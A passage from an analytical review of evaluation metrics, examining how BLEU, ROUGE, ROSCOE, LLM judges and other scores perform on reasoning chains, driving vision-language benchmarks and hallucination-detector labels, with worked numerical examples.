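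The same problem appears on DROP, although the main table doesn't show it. ROUGE-L had a D of −0.749 for redundancy, so a chain with redundant information scored higher in about 87% of pairs. This is because a model can get a high overlap with a passage by copying it. In one DROP example, GPT-3 was asked which event of a Russian military campaign happened first. It copied most of the passage and never answered. This chain scored 0.966 out of 1 on one of ROSCOE's own measures, which compares the meaning of the chain with that of the problem.

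ROSCOE's measures look much better in the table, but four of their five best results are for redundancy, which doesn't make a conclusion wrong. The fifth is for hallucinations, which occurred in only four e-SNLI chains. For coherency errors on GSM8K, the best ROSCOE measure and ROUGE-L were both weak, with D values of 0.219 and 0.120 respectively.

The comparison also favours ROSCOE because its figure is the best result from many measures, most of them tried with three embedding models. With the embedding model that Golovneva and colleagues trained, no ROSCOE measure beat ROUGE-L's 0.557 on e-SNLI.

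### Overlap with a reference chain

BLEU and ROUGE are meant to compare a text with a reference. The results in the appendices are a fairer test of ROUGE because they cover GSM8K and e-SNLI, the only two of the five datasets with explanations written by people. Golovneva and colleagues did not test BLEU.

These are the values of D for GSM8K, leaving out three error types that occurred in fewer than ten chains and had no clear bearing on the calculation:

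| Error type | Chains with the error | ROUGE-L, problem text | ROUGE-L, reference chain | Best ROSCOE measure, reference chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.252 | 0.730 | 0.896 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 0.195 | 0.605 | 0.731 |
| Coherency | 57 | 0.120 | 0.575 | 0.712 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.169 | 0.559 | 0.729 |
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.054 | 0.613 | 0.552 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 0.212 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

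ROUGE-L becomes a useful signal when there is a reference to compare against. Its D of 0.575 for coherency errors means it ranked the chain without the error higher in about 79% of pairs. It also did better than BERTScore, an embedding metric, on all six of these error types. Like the results for German legal reasoning in *BenGER*, this shows that overlap can agree fairly well with human grades on single pieces of reasoning.

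Several features of GSM8K probably help. Grade-school problems have few sensible solutions, and the chains use the same notation for calculations as the references, so correct chains tend to resemble the references. An early mistake can also lower overlap by more than one word. If a chain miscalculates the number of plants in its first line, each later line that uses the result will contain a different number from the reference.

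ROUGE-L may therefore detect that a solution has failed as a whole, without being sensitive to any particular kind of error. Its similar values for all six error types fit this explanation. Golovneva and colleagues did not include a simple control that checks whether the final number is right, so we can't tell how much ROUGE-L adds to that check.

The results for e-SNLI are much less favourable. ROUGE-L had a D of 0.628 for missing steps but −0.351 for coherency errors, so chains with faulty logic scored higher than chains without it in about two thirds of pairs. For commonsense errors, D was −0.647, though only five chains had such an error. A possible reason is that longer chains cover more of the reference but also contain more inferences that could be wrong.

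One e-SNLI chain reaches the wrong conclusion even though nearly all its words come from the problem. In the situation, people are standing in a line for beer and curry, and the claim is that people are standing in line. The model wrote that they are "standing in line for beer and curry, not just standing in line" and rejected the claim.

These chains are also short, often only a few sentences. A single wrong number lowers ROUGE-L less in a longer text, so the GSM8K results are a poor guide to how overlap scores would perform on the longer chains of current reasoning models.

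### Errors inserted into correct chains

Golovneva and colleagues also inserted errors into reference chains from six datasets. These cover logical deduction (EntailmentBank and ProofWriter), mathematics (MATH, AQUA and ASDIV) and science questions that require combining facts (EQASC). They altered half the chains by one of twelve rules, such as removing a step or replacing a number, and left the other half unchanged. The values of D for ROUGE-L on MATH, a set of competition problems, show how much the reference matters:

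| Inserted error | Compared with the reference chain | Compared with the problem text |
|---|---|---|
| One step removed | 0.996 | 0.075 |
| One step negated | 1.000 | 0.023 |
| One number replaced | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| Numbers shuffled | 1.000 | 0.082 |
| Steps shuffled | 0.998 | 0.008 |
| One operation replaced | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Operations shuffled | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The near-perfect values in the middle column are easy to reach, because an unaltered chain is identical to its reference and scores 1. Any drop in score therefore separates the altered chains from the unaltered ones, as in the perturbation tests on translations. The test also can't show false rejections, because it contains no correct chain worded differently from its reference, like the one about rows of turf.

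ROUGE-L still failed completely, with a D of exactly zero, when the error was in an operation, such as a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign. The same happened on AQUA and ASDIV. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that n-gram scores miss small changes within a step, but this can't be the full explanation, because ROUGE-L always caught a replaced number, which is just as small a change. The zero suggests that the altered and unaltered chains had identical scores. Common ROUGE programs discard punctuation and symbols before comparing texts, which would make "16 × 3 = 48" and "16 + 3 = 48" the same. If that is the cause, an evaluator could fix it by writing operations as words. BERTScore, which keeps such symbols, had a D of 0.999 for replaced operations.

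ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it also had a D of zero on MATH when the steps were shuffled. It would give a perfect score to an argument that used a result before deriving it.

### Scoring one step at a time

ROSCOE's own measures try to avoid some of these problems by comparing steps instead of whole texts. They represent each step and each sentence of the problem as an embedding. The alignment of a step $h_i$ with the problem $s$ depends on the sentence $s_j$ that is closest to it in meaning:

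$$\text{align}(h_i \to s) = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. One measure averages this alignment over all steps. Another is used to find missing steps. It aligns each reference step with the candidate chain and keeps only the lowest value. This minimum has an advantage over BLEU and ROUGE because a long chain with one serious gap gets a low score however well the rest matches.

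A step can align with the problem and still use its information incorrectly. In a GSM8K example, Rory orders two sandwiches at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The model counted only one of each item and got $17 instead of $29. Its arithmetic was correct and its sentences closely resembled the problem, so its alignment score was 0.801, near the top of the range on that dataset.

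Another measure uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that two steps contradict each other, and subtracts the highest such probability from 1:

$$\text{Self-Consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\, p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

For coherency errors on e-SNLI, this measure had a D of 0.531 without a reference, while ROUGE-L had a D of −0.351 with one. Looking for contradictions is closer to what an evaluator means by checking logic, although it can't detect two false steps that are consistent with each other.

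ROSCOE's results on inserted errors need some caution because Golovneva and colleagues trained their embedding model on errors of the same kinds. For a measure that compares the embedding of the whole chain with that of the problem, training raised D for replaced numbers on MATH from 0.078 to 0.698. But on the human-labelled GSM8K chains, the trained version's D was only 0.121 for arithmetic errors and 0.080 for factuality errors. The model had apparently learned to recognise artificial errors without getting much better at finding the ones that language models make.

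Choosing a cut-off is also difficult. A score often separated altered from unaltered chains well within one dataset, but the same cut-off can fail on another. For one measure, a cut-off of about 0.95 detects repeated steps in EntailmentBank but would reject almost every chain in EQASC, including the unaltered ones. An agent that switches between kinds of tasks would need a different cut-off for each.

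### Verifiers, formal proofs and LLM judges

Researchers have since moved towards models that assess each step directly. A *step-level verifier* is trained on chains whose steps are labelled, and it predicts whether the next step is correct given the problem and the steps before it. An LLM judge can do a similar job without special training if the evaluator asks it to find the first mistake. Either can accept the solution that counts turf by rows, but both can miss the same errors as the model they check.

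Formal checking avoids that weakness where it applies. If an agent writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks every inference by fixed rules, so plausible wording cannot cause a false step to be accepted. The evaluator must still check that the formal statement expresses the original question. Most everyday reasoning, such as deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund, has no ready formal version.

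LLM judges are common for open-ended arguments. In *Paper2Rebuttal*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a multi-agent system that helps researchers answer peer reviewers, and left BLEU and ROUGE out of the main evaluation. They justify this with one example, in which a reviewer questioned whether a paper was new compared with an earlier method. The researchers' actual reply, which served as the reference, was brief and superficial. A language model that wrote its answer in one go mostly replaced words with synonyms and scored 6.96 out of 100 on BLEU and 18.49 on ROUGE-L. The agent system gave a mathematical reason why the earlier method fails, which Ma, Guo and colleagues consider the better defence despite its different wording.

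This example is weak evidence against overlap scores in general, because the system's developers chose it and judged the replies themselves. Even the supposedly favoured reply had a very low BLEU score, 6.96, so it had little in common with the reference. The example does illustrate that when the reference is a poor argument, a score for resembling it rewards poor arguments, and better matching can't solve that problem.

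Their test of the LLM judge is more informative. Nine AI researchers rated replies to reviews of their own papers, without knowing which system had written them. The test covered 33 review comments with four replies each. The judge's scores agreed fairly strongly with the researchers' ratings (Kendall's τ = 0.646), and both put the four systems in the same order.

However, the judge was much less sensitive to differences in argument quality. The researchers gave the agent system built on GPT-5 mini 3.97 out of 5 for faithfulness and argumentation, and gave plain Gemini 3 Flash 2.88. The judge scored their argumentation 3.59 and 3.56. The two rating scales differ slightly, but that hardly explains why a gap of more than a point almost disappeared. The paper's authors know which experiments they ran, so they can recognise an invented result that reads well, which a judge that sees only the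 text may miss.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even a written chain of reasoning without errors may not show how the model reached its answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods by which a model works through several steps in its internal states and writes out only the result. A model that also writes an explanation could in principle find the answer internally in the same way, while its text gives a different, equally valid derivation.

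Comparing texts can't show whether a model used its written steps to reach its answer. One model might calculate the price of the turf by following its steps, while another already has the answer and writes the same steps afterwards. Their chains would be identical, so BLEU, ROUGE, a human expert and a proof checker would each have to rate both the same. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing the area in the written chain from 16 to 20 and letting the model continue. If it still answers 48 euros without correcting the area, it probably didn't use that step to calculate the price.

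## Driving decisions and their explanations

A self-driving system that explains its decisions has to get both the decision and the reason right. In a common test, a *vision-language model* (a language model that also takes images as input) receives camera images of a road scene and a question such as "What should the car do, and why?" It might answer "slow down, because a pedestrian is crossing", and the evaluator compares this text with a reference answer. The test doesn't carry out the decision, so it can't show whether slowing down would have been safe.

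### The DriveLM score

DriveLM, a widely used benchmark of this kind, asks about recorded city drives that six cameras filmed from all sides of the car. Its questions cover perception (which objects matter), prediction (what those objects will do), planning (which actions are safe) and behaviour (how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go). The final score combines four parts. Chahe and Zhou (2025), in *ReasonDrive*, report all the parts for 12 versions of small vision-language models without giving the weights, but these weights reproduce all 12 of their final scores:

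| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating of the answer |
| Accuracy | 0.2 | Whether the answer is identical to the reference |
| Match | 0.2 | Whether the answer picks out the right objects by their position in the images |
| Language | 0.2 | The mean of BLEU (averaged over four maximum n-gram lengths), ROUGE-L and a tenth of CIDEr |

CIDEr is an overlap score from image captioning that gives rare n-grams more weight. BLEU and ROUGE-L each make up about 7% of the total.

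This small share can still matter. An untuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had the highest judge rating of the 12 (0.73), but its BLEU score for n-grams up to length 4 was 0.01 and its final score was 0.35. The winner, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2, had a lower judge rating (0.62), but a BLEU score of 0.54 and a final score of 0.55. The language part accounts for 0.08 of the difference of about 0.19 between their final scores.

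Accuracy accounts for another 0.14, because all four untuned models had an accuracy of exactly zero. Even random guesses would probably get some questions right, so these models may have answered in the wrong format. If so, a model loses points twice for not writing in DriveLM's style.

### LingoQA and the case for BLEU

The best evidence for overlap scores in driving comes from Wayve, a British self-driving company. Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LingoQA*, wrote 500 questions about 100 four-second video clips, with two differently worded reference answers for each. Human annotators rated the answers of 17 systems from 0 to 1 for correctness. The researchers then compared each system's average rating with its automatic scores, using Spearman's rank correlation:

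| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Time for the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo-Judge, a classifier trained for this test | 0.950 | 10.5 seconds |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.941 | 812 seconds |
| METEOR | 0.876 | 8.0 seconds |
| CIDEr | 0.853 | 0.2 seconds |
| BLEU | 0.835 | 0.1 seconds |

0.835 is a good result for a score that takes a tenth of a second to compute and needs no training. BLEU ranked the best three models in the same order as the human raters, and also put the worst model last. A developer who wants a quick sign that a change in training has helped could reasonably start with BLEU.

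The figure is somewhat inflated, however, because the 17 systems included two groups of people as well as 15 models. The two groups had BLEU scores of 81.0 and 61.7, while no model scored above 15.5, so BLEU easily ranked the people at the top. For the 15 models alone, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.79 for BLEU and 0.93 for Lingo-Judge. BLEU ordered 87 of the 105 pairs of models as the human raters did. Some of the 18 pairs it misordered were models of nearly equal quality, but others were not. In one pair, the model with a BLEU score of 13.8 had an average human rating of 0.371, while the model with a BLEU score of 12.2 had a rating of 0.509.

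The human answers' BLEU scores are also suspiciously high. Other human answers, based on a single frame instead of the whole clip, scored only 10.6 BLEU, although Lingo-Judge accepted 82% of them. So correct human answers can share very little wording with the references. Some answers from the two high-scoring groups may also have served as references, or as drafts for them, which could explain those groups' high scores.

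Lingo-Judge also had an advantage, because Marcu and colleagues trained it on answers to the same test questions. It was less reliable on answers in an unfamiliar style. Human raters gave Fuyu, a model that wrote long and mostly wrong answers, 17.7%, but Lingo-Judge gave it 45.4%. BLEU correctly ranked Fuyu last among the systems in that comparison, with a score of 1.9.

BLEU's main failure was on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model not trained on Wayve's data. Human raters gave it 56.6%, almost level with the 57.1% for Wayve's own model, but its BLEU score was 6.3 against 15.0 for Wayve's. Callison-Burch and colleagues found the same pattern in translation, where BLEU could compare similar systems but not very different ones. Most of the 15 models in the correlation study probably learned from Wayve's data and so wrote in the style of the references.

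### Why a good ranking can hide many errors

Even here, BLEU can be badly wrong for single answers. In one of the printed examples, the traffic lights are green in the reference answer but red in the model's answer. Calculated by hand, the model's answer has a BLEU of 0.76 and a ROUGE-L of 0.83. In another example, the question is how many cars are driving in the car's direction, and the reference answer is "None". The model correctly answers that no cars are driving in its direction, but both scores are 0.

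A score can make many such errors and still rank models well. Suppose overlap is either high or low, and that it is high for 60% of right answers and for 40% of wrong ones. Three models each answer 100 questions:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with high overlap | Wrong answers with high overlap | All answers with high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| B | 60 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
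| C | 40 | 24 | 24 | 48 |

The last column ranks the models in the correct order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But for each model, overlap misclassifies 40 of the 100 answers. For model A, 32 right answers have low overlap and 8 wrong ones have high overlap. The AUROC is 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The ranking is correct because the error rates are the same for every model, so a model with more right answers always has more answers with high overlap. With real data, chance and small differences in style change the order, and the correlation falls below 1.

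Larger differences in style can make the ranking wrong. Suppose model D also gets 80 answers right but words them more freely, so that overlap is high for only 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. That makes 26 answers with high overlap, so D ranks last even though it gets as many answers right as A. Something similar probably happened to GPT-4V.

A correlation of 0.835 across systems is therefore weak evidence that BLEU can judge a single answer. Marcu and colleagues report that Lingo-Judge judged 95.0% of single answers correctly and GPT-4 90.6%, but they give no such figure for BLEU. Single answers matter in driving because one wrong decision at a red light can cause a crash, even if the average is good.

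### Scores for models that can't see the road

A simple way to check a driving benchmark is to remove the images, which should make the score fall sharply. Marcu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on their questions and answers without any images. It had a BLEU score of 10.1, compared with 6.3 for GPT-4V, which did have the video. But Lingo-Judge accepted only 38.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 59.6% of GPT-4V's.

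In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test called DriveBench. They gave 12 models 1,261 questions about 200 DriveLM scenes under 17 conditions. The images were clean in one condition, damaged in 15 (by fog, motion blur or a failed camera, for example), and completely black in one.

Several models did about as well with black images as with clean ones. On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. People got 93% right on a small sample of clean scenes. Some models did use the images. With black images, the accuracy of the largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and that of Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%.

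For open questions, Xie and colleagues report ROUGE-L and the rating of an LLM judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are some of the results for planning, all out of 100:

| Model | ROUGE-L, clean images | ROUGE-L, black images | Judge, clean images | Judge, black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| InternVL2 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 5.7 | 7.8 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
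| Dolphins | 12.9 | 14.8 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 53.1 | 46.8 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

Eight of 11 models had a higher ROUGE-L for planning with black images than with clean ones, while the judge's rating rose for only four of the 11. This count leaves out Oryx, whose ROUGE-L figures for planning and prediction are identical, probably by mistake. On prediction questions, black images cut the judge's rating of Phi-3.5 from 45.1 to 4.9 but its ROUGE-L only from 19.4 to 18.8. The paper plots BLEU results only for prediction with clean images, where models with a high BLEU score also tended to have a high ROUGE-L.

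Even with black images, DriveLM-Agent had a far higher ROUGE-L for planning than any other model had with clean ones. Its developers had fine-tuned it on DriveLM, so it had learned how the reference answers are phrased. The 200 test scenes also come from DriveLM's training set, so the model may have seen some of the questions before. The judge preferred GPT-4o, which wrote long, detailed answers of the kind that lower ROUGE-L's precision.

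### Separating the score from the data

Some of the blind models' success comes from an imbalance in the answers rather than from overlap. In DriveLM's original data, "going straight" is the answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. A program that always gives this answer would be about 78.6% accurate, even if a perfect human grader marked it. A model that looked at the images and got 70% of the questions right in every category would appear worse.

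Xie and colleagues therefore chose scenes with a more even mix of answers, but some imbalance remained. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% on the questions about moving objects under every condition, apparently because they always chose "going ahead", which would have been the correct answer to half of those questions. On the behaviour questions, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. Both scores are close to chance for questions with four options, so removing the images could hardly lower its accuracy.

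A model can also guess some answers from the wording of the question. The questions often name a camera and an object's position in its image, from which a model can guess how the object is likely to be moving. General advice, such as slowing down and keeping a safe distance, is also reasonable in many scenes, even if the model can't see them.

Scoring by word overlap makes the problem with skewed data worse. One of DriveLM's standard answers is "The ego vehicle is going straight. The ego vehicle is driving slowly." (The *ego vehicle* is the car that carries the cameras.) Suppose a model always gives this answer and is always right about the speed. If the reference differs only in the two words for direction, such as "turning left" instead of "going straight", the wrong answer still matches 10 of 12 words and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.83.

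| Answers in the test set | Accuracy | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 78.6% "going straight" | 78.6% | 0.96 |
| Four directions, equally common | 25.0% | 0.88 |

Balancing the data lowers this model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points but its ROUGE-L by only 0.09. To detect this weakness, an evaluator has to balance the data and stop counting the fixed phrases toward the score.

### Where the LLM judges went wrong

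The judge in DriveBench was better than ROUGE-L at detecting missing images, but still far from reliable. In one example, the largest Qwen2-VL model was asked what the car should do about an object behind it to the left. With the image, the model misidentified the object as a stop sign and recommended stopping, and the judge gave this answer 43 out of 100. With a black image, the model described the object as a possible pedestrian and recommended slowing down or stopping, and the judge gave this answer 77. Both recommendations contradicted the reference answer, which was to keep going at the same speed.

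The judge's ratings also depended on what Xie and colleagues included in its prompt. One answer received 86 when the prompt contained only the rubric, the reference and the answer, 65 when they added the question, and 60 when they also described the object. GPT-4, a stronger model, made a similar mistake in LingoQA. It credited a model with identifying a traffic light and stating its colour accurately, although the model had got the colour wrong.

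Current models are probably better judges than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but no judge can determine from a correct answer alone whether the model used the image or guessed. To find out, the evaluator has to intervene, as with written reasoning steps, here by removing or changing the image.

These tests can penalise a model for admitting that it doesn't know. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points when the questions mentioned that the images were dark. Xie and colleagues found that models became more uncertain after such hints, and that some said they couldn't determine the answer. If a car's camera has failed, that response is much better than a confident guess, but it lowers accuracy and would also share few words with the reference.

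### Better wording and worse decisions

In *Structured Labeling Enables Faster Vision-Language Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a DriveLM model with FastDrive, their own smaller model. They replaced free-form descriptions with short labels, so a decision consists of one sideways movement, such as "turn left", and one change of speed, such as "decelerate".

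| Measure | DriveLM model | FastDrive |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU for descriptions of objects | 17.5 | 4.8 |
| ROUGE-L for descriptions of objects | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| Share of relevant objects found | 30% | 53% |
| Decisions identical to the reference | 28% | 39% |
| Decisions that were safe | 59% | 63% |

The model with the higher BLEU score made fewer correct decisions. This is weaker evidence against BLEU than it seems, because the BLEU scores are for the descriptions of objects, not the decisions. It is fairer to compare BLEU with the share of objects found, since both concern perception, but the model with the higher BLEU score also found a smaller share of the objects. ROUGE-L was almost the same for both models.

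Overlap scores matched accuracy more closely when the models described the whole scene, including the weather, the type of road and the traffic lights. FastDrive had higher BLEU (70.4 against 65.1) and ROUGE-L (87.2 against 83.9) scores than the DriveLM model, and it was also more accurate on all eight features of the scene. These descriptions use a small set of fixed terms, so there are few ways to word a correct answer. But a faster version of FastDrive that processes less image data had a ROUGE-L score of only 60.5, even though it was still more accurate than the DriveLM model on seven of the eight features.

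Exact matching also counts a safe decision as wrong if it differs from the reference. Slowing down and keeping a steady speed, for example, may both be safe on the same stretch of road. The last two rows of the table show that 24% of FastDrive's decisions and 31% of the DriveLM model's were safe but differed from the reference. When Jiang and colleagues accept any safe decision, FastDrive's lead shrinks from 11 percentage points to 4.

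### Paths, simulators and the remaining uses of overlap

Many newer systems control the car instead of only answering questions about it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, survey models that turn images and instructions into driving actions. A model may output steering and braking commands, or a planned path as a series of points:

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

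Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the action at time $t$, $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position the car should reach at the $i$-th future step, and $\Phi$ is the number of steps.

*Open-loop* evaluation compares such a path with a recorded drive. Distance in metres is a better measure than shared words, because a left turn and a right turn soon end up far apart even though their descriptions differ by one word. But as with recorded tool calls, a safe path that differs from the recorded one gets a poor score, and the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

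*Closed-loop* evaluation avoids both problems by letting the model drive, usually in a simulator, where each action changes what the model sees next. The evaluator can then check whether the car hit anything, obeyed the signals and reached its destination. Any safe route can pass, and a fluent description doesn't improve the result. However, the result depends on how realistic the simulator is, and it doesn't show whether the model's explanation was true. For example, a car can stop at a red light while the model says it is stopping for a pedestrian. Hu and colleagues mention SimLingo as a system whose developers study whether the model's words and actions agree.

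Researchers still report overlap scores when they modify a model and want to know whether its answers get worse. *Prune2Drive* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes driving models faster by discarding most of the *visual tokens*, the units in which a model processes an image. The paper reports BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr alongside accuracy and a judge's rating on DriveLM, but only the three overlap scores on OmniDrive, a benchmark with video. On a third benchmark, DriveLMM-o1, it instead uses ratings of the model's reasoning, including its risk assessment and adherence to traffic rules.

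In one control experiment, Xiong and colleagues kept only a tenth of the visual tokens and deliberately chose ones that were similar to each other, so the model lost much of the scene. Its accuracy on DriveLM fell by 28%, from 0.81 to 0.58. BLEU fell by 21%, ROUGE by 5% and the LLM judge's rating by only 2%. The scores may cover different types of question, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but in this case BLEU reflected the loss of accuracy much more clearly than the judge's rating did.

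## Short factual answers labelled right or wrong by ROUGE

A language model can state a false answer as confidently as a true one. Researchers call these false answers *hallucinations*, and many have built *detectors* that estimate from the model's behaviour how likely an answer is to be false. An agent with a good detector could look up a doubtful answer before acting on it.

To test a detector, researchers need thousands of answers, each labelled correct or incorrect. Labelling by hand is slow, so they often compare each answer with a reference and call it correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeds a fixed threshold. Mistakes in these labels carry over into the detector's test results.

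### The 0.3 threshold

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, set the ROUGE threshold for a right answer at 0.3. Their detector, *semantic entropy*, has the model answer the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. They checked 200 of the ROUGE labels by hand. The labels were right for 96% of answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and for 89% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage.

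Later papers did the same with various thresholds. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 evaluations of such detectors, five of which used ROUGE. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) has a similar list, in which several papers used a threshold of 0.5 and two tried values from 0.1 to 1.

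The shortcut depends on short answers. Suppose the reference has $k$ words and a correct answer of $n$ words contains all of them in order. Recall is 1 and precision is $k/n$, so

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2k}{n+k}, \qquad \text{which exceeds } 0.3 \text{ only if } n < \tfrac{17}{3}k \approx 5.67\,k$$

With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes if it has up to five words and fails from the sixth. Take the question of when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, with the reference "1813":

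| Answer | Words | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1813" | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| "It was published in 1813" | 5 | 0.33 | Correct |
| "The book was published in 1813" | 6 | 0.29 | False |
| "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" | 12 | 0.15 | False |

A threshold of 0.5 is stricter still and rejects any answer of four or more words.

This probably explains why the labels did so well in 2023. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues showed the model ten questions with answers of a few words each, and it answered in the same style. A chat model without such examples tends to answer in a full sentence.

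### Checking the labels against people

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much the 0.3 threshold distorts research on detectors. They asked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SQuAD, which has longer questions and answers. The prompt told the models to answer as briefly as possible, but they often didn't. ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, each labelled every answer. The judge was given the question and the reference. Refusals counted as false.

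Three people then labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. For finding false answers, ROUGE had a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957, and the judge had 0.736 and 0.957. The paper doesn't print the underlying counts, but these reproduce all its figures:

| | 70 answers false according to people | 130 answers correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE labels false | 67 | 100 |
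| LLM judge labels false | 67 | 24 |

ROUGE accepted only three false answers, the same number as the judge, but it rejected 100 correct ones.

The paper describes ROUGE's precision inconsistently. The abstract calls it extremely low, which fits the figures, while the discussion of the human study calls it high and adds that ROUGE fails to detect many hallucinations. "High" would fit the answers that ROUGE labelled right, since 30 of those 33 were correct.

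Janiak and colleagues wanted to study how ROUGE fails, so they built the sample around cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. These rates therefore make ROUGE, and probably the judge too, look worse than a random sample would.

The figures for the full question set avoid this problem, although they rely on the judge. With no examples in the prompt, the judge accepted 39.0% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and ROUGE accepted 7.8%. ROUGE must therefore have rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted.

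Human labels can also be wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined two sets of summaries that experts had labelled for unsupported claims. When two language models agreed with each other but not with the original label, human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one set and 87% on the other. However, the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them.

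### What the labels did to the detectors

AUROC here measures how reliably a detector gives false answers a higher uncertainty than correct ones. These are results for Mistral on NQ-Open, again without examples in the prompt:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
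| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of an answer are, on average, under the model that generated it. Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal representations. Semantic entropy ranks last under ROUGE's labels and first under the judge's. Answer length alone beats every detector under ROUGE's labels.

Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but they divide by the lower value. The drop from 0.852 to 0.584 is about 31% of the higher value. It is also one of the largest drops in the study. For Llama, the average AUROCs of perplexity and semantic entropy were about 0.01 higher under the judge's labels than under ROUGE's.

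I̶t may even be that perplexity was pointing the wrong way.

For Mistral, longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), so the long answers that ROUGE labels wrong should have looked more certain, which would push the AUROC below 0.5. None of the 216 AUROCs in the study's full tables is below 0.5, which suggests the researchers reversed any detector that did worse than guessing.

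### How a shared dependence on length inflates a detector's score

Many detectors' scores depend on the length of the answer. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73 for three tokens and 0.12 for twenty, so the detector rates the longer answer as more uncertain even though its tokens are just as probable. The scores of two other detectors, Eigenscore and eRank, had correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with length on Mistral's answers.

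When the labels also depend on length, a detector that only measures length can appear to detect errors. In an invented example, a model gives 50 two-word answers and 50 twenty-word answers, half of each group is correct, and every reference is one word. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so the detector's real AUROC is 0.5. ROUGE labels the 25 short correct answers right and the other 75 wrong, including all 50 long ones. An answer labelled right is therefore shorter than one labelled wrong in two thirds of pairs and equally long in the rest. With ties counted as half, the detector's AUROC against the ROUGE labels is 0.83.

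Random labelling errors would do much less harm. If each label has a chance $p$ of being wrong, whatever the answer, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

This form holds if correct and false answers are equally common. With 10% of labels wrong, detectors with true values of 0.80 and 0.70 would score 0.74 and 0.66. Both scores are too low, but the better detector still ranks first. Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that label errors bias the comparison only if they are correlated with the detector's scores. Their main example is answer length, but writing style could have the same effect if it influences both a detector's scores and an LLM judge's labels.

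Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With four repetitions, a detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. They don't name the detector or explain the rise in detail. If they recomputed the ROUGE labels each time, the formula above may explain it, because repetition makes the label depend even more on how short the original answer was. "1813" followed by four copies of itself still scores 0.33 and passes, but "in 1813" repeated the same way scores 0.18 and fails.

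By the judge's labels, false answers tended to be longer, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.634 in the table above. A detector that uses length is therefore not necessarily flawed, but evaluating it with ROUGE's labels greatly overstates how well it works.

### A better score than its threshold suggests

Janiak and colleagues also compared several automatic scores with the judge's labels without fixing a threshold. ROUGE did best, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama's answers and 0.825 for Mistral's. BERTScore reached 0.769 and 0.730. BLEU reached only 0.624 and 0.682, probably because such short answers rarely share a 4-gram with the reference.

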